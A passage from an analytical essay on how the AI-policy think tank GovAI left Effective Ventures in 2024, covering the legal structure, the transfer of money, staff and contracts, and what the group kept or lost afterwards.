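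The post doesn't spell out those costs, but they might have included shared risk. EV ran a careers service, a community organisation, grant-making funds and a country-house conference venue, among other projects, and a lawsuit or scandal at any of them could have hurt the rest. The trustees were responsible for supervising them all. A charity in that position can expose its cautious projects to more risk than they would like, or hold its bolder ones back. A specialist sponsor faces some of the same problems, but supervising projects is its main job.

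EV's trustees called its finances satisfactory, and it did not go bankrupt. Its accounts for the year to June 2024 dropped the usual assumption that a charity will carry on indefinitely, but only because of the planned closure. Its weakness was its free reserves, the money it could use for any purpose. These were £1.3m below zero in June 2024, while GovAI was still part of EV, because so much of EV UK's unrestricted money was tied up in property. The largest holding was the conference venue, Wytham Abbey. EV UK wrote £8.6m off its value and sold it for £6m in November 2025, a year after GovAI had left.

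The wind-down has also been slow. In December 2023 EV could not say whether the charity would still exist after the process. The 2024 accounts gave the expected wind-down date as 2025 or beyond, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* moved that date to 2026 or beyond. GovAI therefore never had to leave a host that was about to close.

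By the end of March 2024, however, EV UK had three trustees, none of whom had been on the board when FTX collapsed. GovAI had joined a charity whose leaders it knew, and within two and a half years other people were in charge. The new trustees continued with the plan to spin out projects. This was fortunate for GovAI, but no sponsorship agreement can guarantee that a sponsor's next trustees will be as helpful.

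### Full independence in 2024

GovAI had always meant to leave EV, but EV's 2023 decision to release all the projects it sponsored may well have sped up the move. GovAI had described the sponsorship as temporary since 2021, yet it formed its UK company only after that decision. It may have begun preparing earlier, and running a fast-growing research group during the busiest period its field had ever had would be enough to explain a delay.

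GovAI had not yet separated from EV at the time of its 2023 annual report, which covers its work up to March 2024. It planned to set up entities in the US and the UK, and warned that this would take "significant staff time". Companies House lists 7 August 2024 as the UK company's incorporation date. GovAI completed its exit from EV UK on 15 November 2024. Some of EV's other projects had already left, and others followed in 2025.

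The UK company is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits. Instead of shareholders, it has members who promise to contribute a fixed sum, usually a token amount, if the company is wound up with debts. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the company is a wholly controlled subsidiary of an American organisation. The parent has tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts. Each entity has its own board, but the American board has final authority because the parent controls the UK company.

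The dates for the American parent are less exact. GovAI was still planning to set it up in spring 2024, and by early 2025 it was describing a "new US entity" with 501(c)(3) status. The parent probably existed by 7 August 2024, if the UK company was its subsidiary from the start. GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) gives the parent's tax number, 99-4000294, and an office in Delaware, so readers can look for the precise dates in the state's company register and the US tax authority's public list of exempt organisations. The dates of formation and exemption may differ by months, although the tax authority often backdates an exemption to the day the organisation was formed, if it applied in time.

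GovAI had planned to become a registered charitable organisation, and it did so in the United States. It describes its UK arm only as a nonprofit company. It has said little about why it chose this structure, though it did say that independence would help it build a global presence, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is American. When 80,000 Hours (2025) left EV, it instead set up two UK bodies, a nonprofit company to run its services and a registered charity to handle donations. Even groups leaving the same sponsor don't need the same legal form. A group should start from where its donors pay tax and where its staff live, since each extra entity needs its own accounts and directors.

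Under the new structure, GovAI's advisory board became a formal board of directors, and its decisions were binding for the first time. This happened seven months after FHI closed and just over three years after the relaunch.

### Whether sponsorship served GovAI well

GovAI left Oxford, which later closed GovAI's former institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, and joined Effective Ventures, which later decided to wind itself up. A group that leaves a troubled host for a new one still faces the risks of depending on a host.

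GovAI nevertheless kept working throughout. It reported "no disruptions to our programs" from the separation, though an organisation is unlikely to publicise disruptions in its annual report. Activity figures are somewhat better evidence. According to EV UK's accounts, GovAI hosted 30 fellows on its training programmes in the year to June 2023 and 39 the following year. Those two years cover FTX's collapse, the whole of the inquiry and the decision to wind EV down. GovAI presumably supplied the numbers itself, but a group in serious trouble would have struggled to host more people. By contrast, FHI could barely hire anyone, even though its host had no bankruptcy or regulator to deal with.

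A sponsored group can survive its host's closure, so the decision model should use the chance that the group itself closes, not the chance that its host does, as the yearly risk of leaving. The two chances are close when a host freezes hiring and lets contracts run out. They can be far apart when a host gives its projects at least a year's notice and helps them set up on their own, as EV did for GovAI but Oxford did not for FHI.

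The case against the sponsorship is that it lasted too long. If GovAI had become independent within a year of relaunching, it would have left EV by October 2022, a few weeks before FTX collapsed. Nobody could have planned for that date, but even without hindsight, a longer stay means more exposure to a sponsor's problems. If a sponsor has a 5% chance of a serious crisis each year (another invented number), the risk to a project is 5% if it stays for one year and about 14% if it stays for three. But leaving earlier would have made GovAI a new organisation with little money in reserve just as a large source of funding for its field disappeared. It would also have needed its own administrators sooner. When it did leave, its operations team more than doubled in size, partly to replace EV's services and partly because the group was growing.

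GovAI could also have asked its sponsor, EV UK, harder questions in 2021. At that time EV UK had no dedicated finance team and did not require incoming trustees to disclose their conflicts. Until early 2023 it also had no formal scheme of delegation, a document that says which decisions belong to the trustees and which to the project leaders. A group choosing a sponsor can ask about these in an afternoon. It should also ask who the sponsor's largest donors are. EV UK, like GovAI, relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding.

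Even so, the sponsorship was probably a good choice. It got GovAI out of Oxford within months, let it hire, and gave it time to build the staff and board it would need later. But relying on a temporary arrangement indefinitely is risky. A group that joins a sponsor can agree on exit terms at the start and register its own dormant company in the first year, which costs little. If the sponsor then gets into trouble, the group already has a company to move into.

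## Carrying out the separation: staff, money, contracts and name

Registering a company is easier than moving the staff, money and contracts, each of which needs its own transfer and often somebody else's consent. EV's projects are the best-documented examples. Their host wanted them to leave after its trustees' decision of November 2023, but the quickest exit still took two or three months and the slowest more than two years.

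### How long EV's spin-outs took

The exit dates below come from the accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) for the year to June 2024 and the following year. The accounts give only the month of the decision, so most of the delays are ranges.

| Project | Spending from its EV UK fund, year to June 2024 | Left EV UK | Months after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy (advice for large donors) | £1.4m | 1 February 2024 | 2–3 |
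| BlueDot Impact (online courses) | £0.5m | 29 February 2024 | 3–4 |
| Giving What We Can (pledges to donate income) | £0.6m | 31 August 2024 | 9–10 |
| GovAI | £2.4m | 15 November 2024 | About 12 |
| Forethought (research on advanced AI) | £0.6m | 28 February 2025 | 15–16 |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | £4.4m | 31 March 2025 | 16–17 |
| Non-Trivial (a fellowship for teenagers) | £0.6m | 11 April 2025 | 16–17 |
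| Centre for Effective Altruism (community building) | £7.3m | Still inside EV in early 2026 | More than 25 |

The figure for Giving What We Can leaves out the donations it passed on to other charities. The figures for Longview and BlueDot cover only part of the year and may include money that EV handed over when the two groups left. 80,000 Hours announced its exit in May 2025, some weeks after the legal date.

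Longview and BlueDot had probably begun preparing to leave before the decision, because a few months is very little time to set up an organisation and move into it. EV UK gives Longview's progress towards leaving as an example of the plans its managers discussed with the trustees that year. Giving What We Can had consulted members and donors before it announced its departure in December 2023. Before the decision, GovAI also intended to leave, but its UK company did not yet exist.

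The two largest projects were among the slowest to leave, but size doesn't fully explain the timing. Forethought and Non-Trivial spent about a quarter as much as GovAI and left months later. They may have had to wait their turn, since EV's small central team handled every exit on top of its ordinary work.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the project that kept EV's old name, has had the longest separation. In early 2024, CEA predicted in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that the separation would take 12 to 24 months, to allow for new legal structures, hiring, visas and intellectual property. CEA later decided to merge with EA Funds, EV's grant-making project. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar set 1 July 2025 as the target for leaving EV as one organisation. The two projects merged on that date but were still part of EV.

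In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar (2026), the chief executive and chief of staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reported that CEA was still part of EV and hoped to leave in early to mid-2026. A version of EV's privacy policy online in July 2026 still described CEA as a sponsored project. CEA's *Cookie Notice* lists an American charity and a British company of its own, but a group can have both before its staff and money have moved.

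### The order of the work

The new entity comes first because it must exist before it can sign anything. Funders come next, since a group shouldn't promise people jobs before it knows who will pay them. Most other tasks can then be done at the same time.

| Task | What can block it | What to settle before announcing the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entity and board | Bank checks, a slow tax exemption, too few willing directors | Country, legal form, and which board has final authority |
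| 2. Funder consent | Grant agreements that name the host | Which grants can move, and who will pay for the first year |
| 3. Restricted funds | A disputed balance, or a recipient that isn't a charity | The date for counting the balance, and the host's final charges |
| 4. Staff contracts | Legal duties to inform and consult, or people who refuse to move | Who belongs to the group, and what pension they will get |
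| 5. Visas | No licence to sponsor foreign workers | A transfer date that leaves nobody without permission to work |
| 6. Intellectual property | A host that owns the work and won't sign it over | What the group will own and what it will only have permission to use |
| 7. Name | A host or another company with a claim to it | Who may use the name, and for how long both sides may |
| 8. Data | People who gave their details to the host, not the group | Which records can move, and what to tell the people in them |
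| 9. Premises | A landlord or host that refuses consent | Where everyone will work on the first day |
| 10. Systems | Email, files and payroll in the host's accounts | The date of each switch, and who provides cover if one fails |

A group can announce its separation before finishing these tasks, but it should already know the answers in the last column. Readers of EV's December 2023 announcement couldn't tell how many projects were leaving, and one asked which were "definitely being spun out". The answer would have affected the jobs of those projects' employees.

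### The new entity and its board

80,000 Hours set up two bodies, a company and a charity. The company, 80,000 Hours Limited, runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. The charity, 80,000 Hours Foundation, owns the intellectual property and takes donations. The company has five directors and the charity has three trustees. One person, a former EV board member, sits on both boards.

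80,000 Hours announced the split without explaining it. One likely advantage is that the name and published work would be safer if somebody sued the company that runs the services. The drawback is that the two bodies need agreements with each other about money and the use of the material, and the person on both boards can't negotiate for both sides.

The new boards also show how few candidates a group like this has. When 80,000 Hours announced them, the company's directors included an employee of Open Philanthropy, and the charity's trustees included EV's general counsel and Longview's chief operating officer. These people knew the work and could start quickly. But a group that leaves its host to gain independence should decide early how its board will handle a director who works for a funder or the old host.

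By early 2026 CEA was the last project inside EV, so unlike the other projects, it could have taken over EV instead of leaving. When a reader of its progress report asked why it was still leaving, CEA replied that it wanted a structure built for one independent organisation. CEA's new structure will need only one chief executive, whereas EV's needs one in each country. A group without strong views about structure might find it quicker to take over an emptying host than to leave it, but it would also take on the host's old liabilities.

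### Moving the money

A project can't simply take its balance when it leaves, because the money belongs to the host. Many grant agreements name the host as the recipient, so the funder has to approve a transfer or write a new agreement. The project also needs to make sure the funder redirects any of its grants that have been promised but not yet paid. In June 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy still owed EV UK £1.8m in grants that EV had already counted as income.

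EV seems to have made the transfers as grants to the new organisations. In the year to June 2025 it recorded grants of £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can UK and £305,889 to Non-Trivial. Giving What We Can's grant was so large because it held donations meant for other charities. A grant agreement lets the host pass on the donors' restrictions along with the money. This matters most if the new body is not a registered charity, because the host's trustees must still ensure that charitable money goes to charitable purposes.

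GovAI's fund at EV UK shows how the money looked from one project's side:

| GovAI's restricted fund | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | £1,231,044 | £1,127,250 |
| Income | £2,515,679 | £280,608 |
| Spending | −£2,446,738 | −£1,402,609 |
| Transfers to other EV funds | −£172,735 | −£5,249 |
| Closing balance | £1,127,250 | £0 |

In the first year GovAI spent about £204,000 a month, so its closing balance would have covered about five and a half months of spending with no new income. EV UK's policy for the charity as a whole was to hold at least six months' costs. GovAI may also have had money at EV's American charity, which publishes separate accounts.

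Of the £172,735 that left the fund that year, £166,235 went back to EA Funds. This was the unspent part of a grant for GovAI to employ someone for two years, and it had to be returned. The other £6,500 went towards running Wytham Abbey, EV's conference venue. Neither sum was an early exit payment. A group that plans to take its whole balance with it should check each grant for money it will have to give back.

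EV UK did not publish the amount it paid GovAI at exit. The £1,402,609 for the second year combines that payment with four and a half months of ordinary spending. If GovAI had kept spending £204,000 a month, it would have used about £918,000 by 15 November, leaving roughly £485,000 to transfer. But GovAI was growing, and if its monthly spending had risen by half, almost nothing would have been left. I guess the payment was a few hundred thousand pounds, but the accounts are consistent with much less.

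GovAI's income also fell sharply in the four and a half months before it left. It received £280,608, compared with about £940,000 at the previous year's rate. The most likely reason is that funders had begun to hold new grants for the new organisation or pay them to it directly. 80,000 Hours recorded no net income in its last nine months at EV UK and covered its spending from a balance of £6.1m. A group without such a balance could run short of cash between its last grant through the old host and its first through the new entity.

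These income figures are lower than what donors gave. EV charged each project for central services and recorded the charge as a reduction in the project's income, so a fund can show negative income. A group that bases its first independent budget on the spending line alone will leave out the cost of the finance, legal and personnel services it was paying for through that reduction.

Money can also remain with the host after the exit date. Three months after 80,000 Hours left, EV UK still held £994,653 for it, as well as £153,495 for Forethought and £118,093 for Non-Trivial. Some delay is normal because late bills arrive and the host must close its books. But the money belongs to the host until the host transfers it, so the exit agreement should set a deadline.

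Much less is known about GovAI's money at Oxford in 2021. In GovAI's annual report for that year, Garfinkel records $3.8m in new funds for the coming years and does not mention a transfer from the University. FHI's large Open Philanthropy grant belonged to the institute as a whole, so GovAI probably had a clear claim only to money that donors had given specifically for its work. Because the Faculty of Philosophy was so slow, GovAI may also have found it easier to raise new money than to get existing funds transferred.

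### Staff contracts and visas

In Britain, the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006, known as TUPE, protect employees when an organised activity passes from one employer to another. The regulations cover universities and charities as well as companies. They apply if the activity keeps its identity after the move, which is likely when a research team keeps its people, programme and name.

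Everyone assigned to the group then moves to the new employer automatically, with the same pay, conditions and length of service. The new employer also takes on most existing liabilities, such as a discrimination claim that an employee has already brought. The two employers can't agree to ignore the rules. An employee can refuse to move, but usually loses the job without redundancy pay.

Three details matter especially to a group leaving a university:

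- A fixed-term contract moves with its original end date. Leaving does not by itself fix the short contracts through which FHI shrank.
- Occupational pensions are largely outside the protection. The new employer has to offer a pension, but it can be much less generous than a university's.
- Both employers must inform employees' representatives before the move, and must consult them if they plan changes that affect staff. If they don't, a tribunal can award up to 13 weeks' pay to each affected employee.

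The old employer must also give the new one written details of the transferring staff at least 28 days before the transfer. Whether the rules apply depends on the facts of each move, so a group should take legal advice before it settles on a date. The rules don't govern American contracts, so a group with staff in both the UK and the US needs two procedures.

EV's projects seem to have moved their staff without mass dismissals. EV UK's average workforce fell from 109 to 68 between the two financial years, and it made no redundancy or termination payments in the second. This is consistent with most of those who left moving with their projects, although some may have resigned.

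Visas for foreign staff can delay the whole separation. A British work visa usually ties its holder to one sponsoring employer, and a new company can't sponsor anyone until the Home Office grants it a licence. When TUPE applies, the new employer can take over responsibility for sponsored workers, but it must have a licence or apply for one promptly. When TUPE doesn't apply, each person may need to make a new visa application before starting work. It is safest to get the licence before setting the transfer date. If that isn't possible, the old host could keep employing the sponsored staff for a few months while they continue their work, provided its lawyers approve.

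### Published work, name and data

An employer in Britain normally owns the copyright in what its employees produce at work, though many universities let academics keep the rights to their papers. The host may therefore own the group's website, datasets, teaching materials and logo. To transfer copyright, the host has to sign a written document. A friendly host will probably sign readily, so the group should ask while relations are good. It should also check in whose name its web address is registered.

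GovAI kept its name through both moves, but it had to replace its website and branding when it left Oxford. The American parent is the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., and its British subsidiary has the same name without the "Inc."

EV's history shows the risk of not clearly assigning a name. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours formed the charity in 2011 under its old name, and it later started a project with the same name. Until the charity became Effective Ventures, a donor or journalist could easily have confused it with the project, which is a particular problem when one of them is in trouble.

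Transferring personal data to the new organisation needs its own legal basis. While a group is inside a host, the host is legally responsible for its mailing lists, job applications and personnel files, and the people listed in them may never have heard of the new organisation. GovAI received more than 1,500 applications for its Winter 2025 fellowship, up from about 300 a year earlier, and left EV in mid-November 2024, so it may have had to move many applicants' details during a recruitment round. A group can avoid some of this work by deleting old records and running its next round from the new entity. It also needs a new privacy notice, which GovAI's American and British entities share.

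### Premises and systems

A lease commits the tenant to years of rent, so a host has a strong reason to transfer it to a departing group. In June 2024 EV UK owed £3.5m in future lease payments. A year later it owed £55,000, mainly because it had transferred one lease and was about to transfer another. The landlord normally has to agree to a transfer, and may ask the old tenant to guarantee the new one's rent, since a new company has no payment record. A group can put off taking on a lease by renting desks from its old host, but it should get this agreement in writing, with a notice period.

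Systems are less of a legal problem but can cause more trouble on the day of the transfer. Staff need working email, payroll, insurance and access to their files from the first morning. It helps to run the new payroll and accounting system for at least a month beforehand, and to ask the host to forward email for much longer than that afterwards. FHI lost the ability to update its website while it was still part of Oxford, so a group on bad terms with its host should copy what it is entitled to keep before it announces anything.

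### What the move costs

Open Philanthropy recommended $460,000 to EV for the costs of CEA's spin-out in Britain, and made a simultaneous grant to EV's American charity for the same purpose. Its page on the British grant doesn't give the size of the American one, so $460,000 is a minimum for the two together. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs* (2024) dates the award to July 2024. CEA had 42 core staff at the end of that year, so the British grant was about $11,000 per person. CEA is a poor guide to what a small research group would pay, though, because it runs conferences, websites and community grants in several countries.

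The permanent costs are probably larger. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, to cover finance, legal work, personnel, property and other administration. Nine people moved over from EV's operations staff. CEA's total spending still rose by only 0.4% that year, excluding EA Funds and an office building it had taken over. Some of the new salaries presumably replaced charges CEA had been paying EV, and Zach and Oscar also mention lower non-staff spending.

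These figures exclude leaders' time. Garfinkel called managing GovAI's exit from Oxford and its change of leadership "our key priority for the past year". The heads of policy, strategy and operations did most of the work, which took several months. Only one of the three had administration as their main job, so the move also took time that the other two would otherwise have spent doing or directing research.

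Projects that leave a closing host late may face an extra cost. EV UK's project staff fell by 40% between the two financial years, from 93 to 56, but its support staff fell by only 25%, from 16 to 12. A charity needs an audit, a payroll and someone to deal with regulators whether it has eight projects or one. As other projects leave, those that remain must pay a larger share of these costs or find a funder to cover them. A group can reasonably let others go first and learn from their mistakes, but it should ask its host beforehand how the central charges will change once they leave.

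## What the Centre for the Governance of AI kept, gained and gave up

GovAI clearly survived the separation as an organisation. It is harder to say whether its capacity survived, because some parts of a group's capacity can grow while others shrink. A group can complete a separation and still lose what made it worth moving, for example if its researchers leave and only the name and legal entity remain. Researchers can also carry on together under another name.

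### Tests for surviving capacity

Each part of a group's capacity needs its own measure, and each has a readily available figure that is easy to misread.

| Part of capacity | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many of the original team remain, and how many leavers still work with the group | Headcount, which can rise while everyone experienced leaves |
| Programmes | Which activities from before the move still run, and how many people take part | Applications, which show outside interest |
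| Output | How much the group publishes for its size, and on what | Papers begun before the move, and citations of old work |
| Influence | Decisions that outsiders made differently because of the group | Meetings, events and memos |
| Funding | Months of spending in hand, and the largest donor's share | Total income |
| Standing | Whether people who are free to refuse, such as governments and senior recruits, still say yes | The group's description of itself |

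Damage from a move should show within a year or so, when people decline to move or a programme misses a round. Figures from four or five years after the move mostly reflect how well the leaders have run the new organisation and what has happened in its field.

GovAI published a list of its team when it relaunched in October 2021, four months after leaving Oxford. The list is a usable baseline, though it omits anyone who dropped out in between. Most of the later figures also come from GovAI, including those that EV printed in its accounts. GovAI completed its first independent audit in 2025, but an audit covers finances, not figures such as the number of fellowship applicants.

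### Who stayed and who left

The move changed little at first. GovAI worked in the same Oxford building as FHI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still an FHI fellow. He had been with GovAI and its predecessors for five years, since the Yale research group. Staff could still see the same colleagues while working for a different employer. This made the move safer, but it also made the first year a poor test of how GovAI would manage without Oxford.

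At its relaunch, GovAI named ten core team members and one more who would join soon. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists leaders and authors but not the whole staff, so the last column below uses GovAI's *Team* page from late November 2026.

| Person | Role in October 2021 | In the 2025 report | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Acting director | Executive director | Executive director |
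| Markus Anderljung | Head of policy | Director of policy and research | Principal researcher |
| Noemi Dreksler | Survey researcher | Author of four papers | Senior research fellow |
| Robert Trager | Strategic modelling lead | Co-author of two pieces | International governance lead |
| Allan Dafoe | President | Absent | Affiliate, works at Google DeepMind |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead | Absent | Affiliate, works at Google DeepMind |
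| Toby Shevlane | Research fellow, about to join | Absent | Affiliate, runs Mantic, an AI forecasting company |
| Anne le Roux | Operations manager | Absent | Absent, left for the AI company Anthropic in early 2023 |
| Anton Korinek | Economics of AI lead | Absent | Absent, was a professor at the University of Virginia in 2024 |
| Alexis Carlier | Head of strategy | Absent | Absent, destination unclear |
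| Eoghan Stafford | Strategic modelling researcher | Absent | Absent, destination unclear |

Four of the eleven were still on the team after five years, a loss of about 18% a year. Trager is a partial case because by 2024 he was also directing the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) says that its core research team included academics it did not officially employ.

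Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this turnover is not obviously worse than at FHI, which extended perhaps 30% of its short contracts. But GovAI's losses fell heavily on its managers. Anderljung, Carlier and le Roux had handled most of the move from Oxford, and only Anderljung remains. Le Roux left more than a year before GovAI had to separate from EV, so the group made its second move without the person who had run operations during the first.

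GovAI kept more of its wider network. In October 2021 it named 18 affiliates, who worked elsewhere and collaborated with it. Eleven still had a formal connection to GovAI in November 2026. Nine were still affiliates, Jeffrey Ding had joined the board, and Jonas Schuett, now Jonas Freund, had become a senior research fellow. This is probably the better measure of continuity for a group whose members had always worked in many places.

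Some of the people GovAI recruited after it left Oxford have also left. Lennart Heim arrived as a fellow with limited experience, became a leading expert on the governance of computing power within two years, and left for the think tank RAND. Emma Bluemke, who built up the fellowship programme, left for Anthropic. A group's capacity depends on whether it can replace such people, and GovAI has done so partly from its own programmes. John Halstead was a visiting scholar in May 2024 and director of research by November 2026.

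GovAI has run its own administration less smoothly. Ryan Fugate, Abraham Rowe and Katherine Gilmore have each led operations since it began preparing to leave EV. The November 2026 page lists about 60 people, and fewer than half have research titles. The others manage research, recruit, run programmes or handle administration. Some of this work supports the fellowships, and some replaces services a host used to provide.

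More than half of GovAI's researchers are visiting scholars on one-year terms, and its research fellows have renewable two-year terms. These researchers have no more job security than FHI's had, but GovAI, rather than a university faculty, decides whether to renew their terms.

### Fellowships, London and Washington

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which people new to the field carry out a research project under supervision. According to GovAI, an early cohort had only four people and little structure. The programme has since grown every year:

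| Calendar year | Fellows | Applications | Full-time staff at year's end | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not published in the later reports | Not published in the later reports | Not published in the later reports |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | About 20 | $3.9m |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 30 | $6.07m |
| 2025 | 74 or 81 | 18,000 | 40 | $11.9m |

The 2025 report gives inconsistent figures for the number of fellows. Garfinkel's introduction gives 74, while the chapter on training gives 81, an increase of 125%, which matches the previous year's figure of 36. The more cautious figure is 74, which is still more than double the previous year's.

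The totals of 30 and 39 fellows in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* cover financial years, so they may differ from the figures above. The application figures are harder to reconcile. EV reported about 300 applications for the Winter 2024 round and more than 1,500 for Winter 2025. If GovAI received 9,700 in 2024, about 8,000 must have come from outside those rounds, and GovAI doesn't explain how it counts applications. Both series show a steep rise, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

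In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. Its first Washington cohort started that October. The research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025 and gained new groups for risk management and threat modelling (working out in detail how somebody could use AI to cause harm).

A second Washington cohort ran from June to August 2026, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). On 13 November GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office there and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. GovAI says its full-time fellowships now take more than a hundred people a year. At least four of the fellows listed in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) had become research scholars by November, so the programme also supplies GovAI's own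 staff.

Some of GovAI's relaunch plans seem to have lapsed. In 2021 it planned to hold an annual conference and award prizes for student research, but neither appears in its annual reports for 2023 or 2025. This may not be a failure, since GovAI had said it would experiment for about two years and drop whatever did not work.

### Research output

GovAI described 2023, 2024 and 2025 in turn as its most productive year. The number of publications gives this claim little support:

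- Garfinkel lists about 24 papers and reports from GovAI's team in 2021, the year of the move.
- GovAI lists about 37 for the fifteen months to March 2024, or roughly 30 a year.
- Effective Ventures put the total for 2024 at approximately 24, though it may have missed the end of the year.
- GovAI lists 28 for 2025.

GovAI's spending tripled between 2023 and 2025, while its number of publications stayed about the same. Much of the money went on fellowships and a new office. Counting publications also gives a short paper the same weight as a long report, and leaves out unpublished advice to governments and companies, which GovAI says has increased. But a funder who paid for growth to get more published research has so far received little extra.

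The 2021 figure is also weaker evidence about the move than it seems, because research takes months or years and GovAI must have begun many of those papers while it was part of Oxford. Output in the following years is a better test, and it didn't collapse once the papers begun at Oxford were finished.

The subjects of GovAI's publications have changed more than their number. In 2021 its members published in *Security Studies*, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and *The Journal of Politics*, and wrote a history of the failed 1946 plan for international control of nuclear weapons. The 2025 publications cover AI companies' safety practices, regulation, AI agents, biological risks and effects on jobs. One report estimates that a certain improvement in AI's biological capabilities could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Another compares the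 cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

These reports are more useful to officials making decisions. But GovAI has moved away from slower historical and theoretical research, which was one of its strengths at Oxford. Dafoe's departure may explain part of the change, since he wrote or co-wrote much of the older research.

### Influence

Figures for fellows, applications, staff, publications and spending show that GovAI is busy and that people want to join it, but not that any decision turned out better. EV reported that citations of GovAI's research rose from under 1,800 in 2023 to over 2,100 in 2024, but even citations are ambiguous, because some of these must have been to papers from the Oxford years.

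Choices made by outsiders are better evidence:

- The European Union made Anderljung a vice-chair in drafting its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.
- The British government took GovAI staff on secondment.
- Expert witnesses cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper with several GovAI authors, in testimony to the US House and Senate.
- The UK AI Security Institute co-hosted a conference with GovAI in November 2024, where companies, academics and civil society groups discussed safety commitments.

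These people and institutions could easily have turned to someone else, so their choices suggest that GovAI kept its reputation after leaving Oxford, though not how much difference its advice made. Some of GovAI's clearest effects also come from its Oxford years. According to Garfinkel, a 2020 paper by Dafoe and others on cooperation between AI systems led to a $15 million foundation for the subject. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI.

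GovAI also measures its influence through its former fellows. About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In a 2024 survey, respondents estimated that, on average, the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Those estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened without the fellowship, made by people who are grateful for it. GovAI accepts fewer than one in 200 applicants, and people that strong might have found good jobs anyway.

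GovAI could get a better estimate by comparing the last applicants it accepted with the first it rejected, who should be nearly as capable. With 40 people in each group, it could detect only a large difference, such as 60% of one group working in the field against 30% of the other, but it could combine several years of applicants to detect smaller ones. GovAI has already built a database of its former fellows' careers, so it would mainly need to follow up the rejected applicants.

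### Independence or demand

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Policymakers then "quite abruptly, awakened" to AI, as Garfinkel put it in GovAI's report on 2023. Any competent group in the field had a chance to grow after that, so simply comparing GovAI before and after the move would overstate how much independence helped.

The best evidence for the effect of the move comes from the period before demand surged, but that lasted only about a year. In that time GovAI raised $3.8m, recruited, and expanded its fellowship, which had once had four people, to 12 a year. Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given the group more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development. GovAI was therefore already growing before the surge, but from a small base, and 12 fellows is far fewer than 81.

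GovAI received about 28 applications for each place in 2023 and more than 220 in 2025, as applications rose 27-fold while places roughly tripled. Its growth therefore depended on how quickly it could find money, supervisors, staff and desks. A group under a hiring and fundraising freeze like FHI's could have added few of these, however many people applied.

Demand and independence both contributed to GovAI's growth, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage. Funders paid for expansion because of the surge in demand, which also filled the fellowships with strong candidates. Independence from the Faculty let GovAI use the money. The surge probably explains most of the growth, because GovAI was still small after a year of independence from Oxford.

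Leaving EV seems to have mattered much less to GovAI than leaving Oxford. Spending almost doubled in 2025, GovAI's first full year on its own, but it was already growing before it left. Staff numbers rose by half during 2024, most of which GovAI spent inside EV. In spring 2024 it was also close to securing a commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years, "including room for growth".

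### University standing

GovAI gave up its status as an Oxford research centre and now calls itself a think tank. It can't award degrees or academic titles, and its researchers need a post elsewhere to supervise doctoral students. A young academic who wants a permanent university job may also see a year at a think tank as riskier than a year at Oxford.

Individual members kept some of GovAI's connection to Oxford. In 2024, Trager had a post at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government as well as his role at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Toby Ord, a former FHI researcher who sat on GovAI's board until 2026, is a senior researcher at the same initiative. These ties are personal, so GovAI would lose them if those people left.

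The loss of status hasn't visibly deterred governments or applicants. By 2021 GovAI had spent several years building a reputation as part of Oxford, and it kept its name and publication record when it left. A group that left a university in its first year would have had much less to keep. Demand also helped, since officials who urgently needed advice on AI after 2022 had few established places to ask.

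GovAI now says that it left the university in 2021 "in order to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit". This simplifies the departure by leaving out Dafoe's job offer and the three years under EV.

### Dependence on a few funders

A university no longer controls GovAI's money, but GovAI now depends on a small group of foundations and wealthy donors. GovAI has said that most of its funding up to the time it was part of EV came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In its 2025 report, it thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and people who gave through two donation platforms. In the two previous years, it also named the Waking Up Foundation, a few individuals or families, and anonymous donors.

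Published grants show only Open Philanthropy's minimum share of GovAI's funding. It recommended $441,613 in February 2025 (Good Ventures, *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)*, 2025) and $2.8m in June (Good Ventures, *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, 2025). Together, the two grants equal about 27% of GovAI's spending that year. The true share was probably much higher, because this figure excludes another grant in May 2025 and any money left from earlier commitments.

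GovAI has been trying to find more donors for years, with limited success. In its report on 2023, it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later it expected to hire one in 2025. Nobody on its November 2026 team page has a fundraising title. Longview is a useful second source of funding, but it advises donors who often share Coefficient Giving's priorities, so the two could lose interest in the same work at the same time.

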